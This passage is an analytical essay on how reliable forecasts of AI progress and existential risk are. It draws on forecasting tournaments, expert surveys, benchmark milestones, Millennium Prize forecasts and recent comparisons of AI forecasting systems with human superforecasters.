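The best evidence that forecasting skill transfers comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers. The project won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. Each year the project gave the most accurate 2% the title of superforecaster, and about 70% of them kept it the following year. Across all forecasters, the correlation between accuracy in one year and accuracy in the next was 0.65. The questions were diverse, so knowledge of one country or conflict can't be the whole explanation.

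Some of the skill could also be taught. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took about an hour to read and covered base rates, common biases and the difference between calibration and resolution. The trained group was more accurate than the untrained group in all four years.

Kokotajlo thinks these are general truth-finding skills and worth imitating, but says the project provides no direct evidence about how predictable advanced AI is. The project's questions were short-range, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A forecaster could do very well on them and still be very bad at distinguishing a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

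There is also evidence that skill can fail to transfer between tasks that look very similar. The St. Louis weather forecasters were calibrated for rain at a gauge but not for rain in the surrounding area. In Tetlock's long-range study, specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but made no difference to forecasts about borders.

So the premise about transfer is too strong if it means that a good record in other fields is irrelevant. I expect a person with such a record to make fewer elementary mistakes about AI, such as ignoring base rates. But this isn't enough to give us calibrated probabilities of catastrophe, or to tell us whom to believe when people with different kinds of expertise disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters,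 and four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

### Breaking the question into parts that can be checked

AI forecasters get no feedback on the final question, but they can get it on some of the questions that lead up to it. Armstrong and Sotala recommend that forecasters break the problem into parts, build models that they can calibrate with existing data, and make interim predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, and that a good record on some milestones is evidence of accuracy on others.

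Interim milestones help more with forecasting timelines than with forecasting existential risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance that AGI, if it arrives by then, causes a catastrophe, for an overall risk of 5%. Milestones can test the forecaster's judgement about the 50%, but they are a much weaker test of the 10%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the reasons forecasters gave in the existential risk tournament especially lacked quantitative models of how AGI would lead to catastrophe.

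Even timelines have a part that is hard to check. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that requires a new insight. They used the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when they wrote, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody knew how to estimate. A forecast based on computing power may be exactly right about computing power and still be wrong about AI if AI depends on a missing idea.

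People can also make mistakes when they combine estimates. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Someone who averages the yearly figures gets 1%, and someone who adds them up gets 100%. All three calculations use the same estimate for next year, so checking that estimate wouldn't reveal the mistake.

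Outcomes could also mislead forecasters, as they misled the typhoid doctor. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasts affect funding, regulation and how much attention a problem gets. If a forecast of 20% leads governments to take precautions and no catastrophe follows, the forecaster will look alarmist even if 20% was a good estimate of the risk without the precautions. Forecasters could avoid some of this by saying which policies they assume, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that weren't adopted.

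### How to treat a probability that nobody has checked

Lack of evidence that a forecaster is calibrated doesn't show which way their estimates are biased. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI risk estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to work on it. They accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk for some reasons, but they find these reasons less persuasive and set them aside because they think those who want restrictive policies bear the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for policymaking, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

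Past forecasters have erred in both directions. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, although the underestimate was statistically clear only at five years. At first, the Dutch forecasters at Zierikzee gave probabilities that were too high, as did the tornado forecasters. These errors are perhaps a weak reason to expect overestimates of rare and dramatic events, but they are nowhere near enough to determine how much to lower a 10% forecast of an AI catastrophe.

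A more basic worry is that some stated probabilities may not reflect any stable belief. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the existential risk tournament, asked members of the public about existential risk in different ways. The median answer was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, with another that asked for odds and showed different examples. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from the examples and how much from asking for odds. Either way, it is hard to see how both answers could express what the public believed. One of the tournament's researchers expected a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had settled views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with odds. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could still matter.

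Wording affects experts' timelines too, though much less. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same definition differently can move expert estimates by 10 to 15 years. In one large survey, the median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which could explain some of the 69-year gap.

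Governments still have to decide which precautions to take. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a loss worth $200 billion. It passes a simple cost-benefit test if the chance of the loss is above 0.5%. A government that turns it down is acting as if the chance is lower, even if nobody states a probability. Refusing to state one mostly makes the judgement harder for others to criticise.

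Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that their claim about restrictions is itself a confident claim about a risk they consider too uncertain to estimate, and that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. I think the reader is right. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's later *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for the view that general-purpose technologies have historically taken decades to transform economies. Predicting how AI will spread from that history also requires choosing a set of similar past cases.

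Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, preparing for several plausible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. Decisions then depend less on any one probability estimate. But planners can't prepare for everything, and deciding which futures are plausible still requires a rough judgement of their probability.

Armstrong drew a different lesson from his work with Sotala. In an online discussion of Shanteau's paper, he called expert opinion on AI timelines nearly worthless, but thought some conclusions about how AIs would behave were far more solid, because they rest on arguments that others can examine and depend less on expertise. He compared this to the iPhone. People failed to predict when such a device would arrive, but once it did, the usual economics of copying and competition applied. He was fairly confident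 that AI would be very risky if it emerged, but had no idea when or how it would emerge.

We can check an argument's logic without waiting for an outcome. But the arguments Armstrong had in mind start from assumptions about what kind of agents advanced AIs will be, which could be wrong. Someone who finds the arguments convincing still has to judge how likely the assumptions are to hold, and has no record of scored forecasts to show how good that judgement is.

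## How AI forecasts have scored, and what can stand in for feedback

We can score some forecasts about AI because their deadlines have passed. The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Philip Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions about events between the near future and 2100, and could earn money by persuading each other. One aim was to find out whether people who predicted the near future well held different views about distant risks.

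According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%.

The experts weren't a cross-section of their fields, so the 6% partly reflects who signed up and who stayed. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about existential risk. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

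### The tournament's first scores

By 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
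| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would have been wrong on all of them. The results in the table are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

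The experts' advantage on AI may come from a tendency to expect faster progress than superforecasters do, rather than from knowing more about AI. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there both groups expected too much, and the experts were further off. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and experts $3.50.

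Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be luck. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple formulas, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

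Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. If the more accurate participants had clearly leaned towards high or low estimates, we would have had a reason to trust one side without waiting until 2100. As it is, the scores are almost no help in choosing between 1% and 6%.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-run risk despite this result. With 169 people, a correlation stronger than about 0.15 would have been statistically significant, but a score based on 38 questions includes a lot of luck, which would make any real correlation look weaker. The questions also weren't well suited to separating the participants most concerned about AI from those least concerned. According to a summary of the tournament, the two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people expect the same things to happen by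 2030 and disagree only about what happens later, scoring them in 2030 can't show which of them is right.

### Researchers' forecasts from 2016

An older set of forecasts did better. In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers responded to a survey by the research group AI Impacts. Part of it was about when AI would be able to do each of 32 specific tasks, such as writing a top-forty song. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers after six and a half years in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. The researchers had expected about 9 of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that 10 were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19.

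That is a modest success, since someone who knew in advance only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly swapped the researchers' dates between tasks, their score worsened to 0.31, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. Making every date 1.5 times nearer or further away also worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27.

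Levermore gave the count of 10 a 90% range of 7 to 15, because scoring each task meant judging whether a leading laboratory could have done it within a year if it had tried. The scoring method rounded most probabilities down, which probably made the researchers look somewhat worse than they were. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, another review of the same 32 forecasts, also concluded that the researchers got the overall pace of progress about right.

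Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. Researchers surveyed in 2016 got the overall pace of progress right on 32 narrow tasks, though progress was faster than they expected in writing and coding and slower in robotics and game playing. Their median date for human-level AI was 2056, and their accuracy on the narrow tasks is only slight evidence for that date.

### What forecasters expected for the Millennium Prize Problems

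In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters also take part.

One of the panel's first questions was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part in that round, in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve another of the problems, or substantially help to solve it, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The median superforecaster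 gave 20.5% for 2030.

AI reached that point within about a year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of unpredictable progress.

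The panel's question still isn't settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Golden (2026), in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, found the Riemann hypothesis still on Clay's list of unsolved problems hours after the announcement.

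For the answer to be yes by the end of 2030, a proof must appear in a suitable outlet by the end of 2028. Even that might be too late, because the Clay Institute took seven years to recognise the proof of the Poincaré conjecture. At that pace, it would recognise a proof published in 2027 in 2034, and everyone who gave a low probability of a yes by 2030 would get a good Brier score.

The rules also make it hard to tell what the 20% meant. A panelist should have answered 20% if they thought AI had a 60% chance of solving a problem in time and the Clay Institute had a one-in-three chance of then recognising the solution by the deadline. A panelist who put those chances at 25% and 80% should also have answered 20%. The two will get the same score, even though they had very different expectations about AI.

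Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 40% for 2030 and suspected that the Clay Institute's rules were lowering other people's forecasts. He was influenced most by a remark in early 2025 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. That was close to the right date, although a competitor solved one first. Mayland had to judge whether Hassabis was being realistic or just promoting the company, and nobody had a long record of such remarks to check.

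The rules don't explain everything, because other forecasts were also far too late. In November 2025, a small group on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of December 2059 for solving the Riemann hypothesis, as shown beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved only to 2035 just before the proof. Some of that delay comes from people rarely updating their forecasts. But the mathematician Terence Tao had also recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. After OpenAI's result in September, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

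They did have some public evidence. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but made progress on a related problem along the way. A reader could take that as a sign that a proof was still far off or that it was getting closer.

The most extreme forecast came from Claude, which gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. One outcome can't prove that 0.05% was wrong, but the proof is strong evidence in favour of someone who said 5%, because they gave it 100 times the probability. But people mostly share forecasts like Claude's after they have failed, so we don't see the thousands of 0.05% forecasts for things that didn't happen.

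The same problem affects broader claims that forecasters always underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) calls AI an anomaly where normally successful forecasting methods seem to fail, and cites a long list of failures. It adds that some experts don't think there is a special problem. A list of failures can't settle whether there is one, because it leaves out the forecasts that were right or too optimistic. The tournament is better evidence because its organisers chose the questions in advance, and its AI forecasts were clearly too low.

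People can also overreact to a single surprise. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the probability on betting markets that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the new price is an overreaction.

### Which short-run indicators help

Forecasts of some indicators can be settled much faster than forecasts about a mathematical prize. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can do by how long the tasks take human experts. In April 2026, the best model could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for this record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the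 public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left before the forecast date. The forecasts will almost certainly be too low. The median expert also didn't expect the record to reach eight hours until 2030, although that takes less than one and a half more doublings and the record had just doubled in a few weeks.

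Results like these seem to be changing people's minds. The panel twice rated how much AI will affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, roughly halving the gap between them. Superforecasters may be learning from the outcomes they got wrong, though we can't rule out that they simply followed the change in expert opinion.

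Like other milestones, METR's record is a better test of timelines than of risk estimates. An indicator helps test risk estimates only if people who disagree about the risk also disagree about the indicator. Superforecasters and experts disagreed on at least one question in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. But this disagreement is mainly about timelines, and the question will provide only one outcome.

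### Scoring people on what others forecast

Another substitute for feedback is to score people on how well they predict each other's forecasts, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. The 2022 tournament did this, and the participants who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

This method has some merit. It asks people to predict the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members, as it was in the tournament. Someone who has understood the arguments on all sides may also be better at predicting both other people's forecasts and actual events.

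But people can agree and be wrong. For example, anyone who had perfectly predicted the superforecasters' views on the Olympiad would have answered 2.3%. Suppose the true risk is 10% and almost everyone says 1%. A participant who correctly believes 10%, and knows what the others think, will predict 1% for them and get a perfect score. A participant who believes 1%, and assumes that everyone agrees, will get the same score. People with common opinions therefore have an advantage if they tend to assume that others think as they do. This could explain why the best predictors gave low estimates, even if those estimates are no more accurate.

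These questions are also easy to misread. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would then choose each one as the closest match to what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after critics objected.

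The difference matters because very different beliefs can lead to the same answer. One panelist might be sure that progress will be moderate, giving rapid progress almost no chance, but still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would call it rapid, and otherwise expect nobody to, which also makes the average share 23%.

The panel's AGI question also depends on a vote, but panelists answer it with a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. A vote is a reasonable way to settle a question about a vague concept, and it eventually produces an outcome, but it means panelists are forecasting expert opinion as well as AI.

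### AI forecasting systems

AI systems have become good forecasters. They usually consist of a language model and a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the chance that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources in five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, but forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

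The evidence on short-run questions is much better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup.

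It is less clear whether AI systems have caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that they have. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Some questions also come with a current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had convincingly beaten that price, so a system could do well on those questions just by copying it.

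For AI risk, the more serious limit is that these systems earned their good record on ordinary questions. Alexander points out that it may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how a policy would change the chance of some outcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. There is also little data on how they do on long-term or very unusual events. Two systems gave chances of 1% and 2.2% for a US–China treaty to slow down AI, and Alexander, who supports such a treaty, concluded that they were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he has no scored forecasts of that kind to check, and he admits that it looks bad to reject their answer the first time it conflicts with his views.

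Researchers at the institute get more feedback on conditional forecasts by using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. They can replay a game from the same point many times, change one decision and count the outcomes, which gives them frequencies that history doesn't provide. Anyone relying on the results for AI policy would first need evidence that a system that is calibrated when forecasting the game is also calibrated when forecasting the world.
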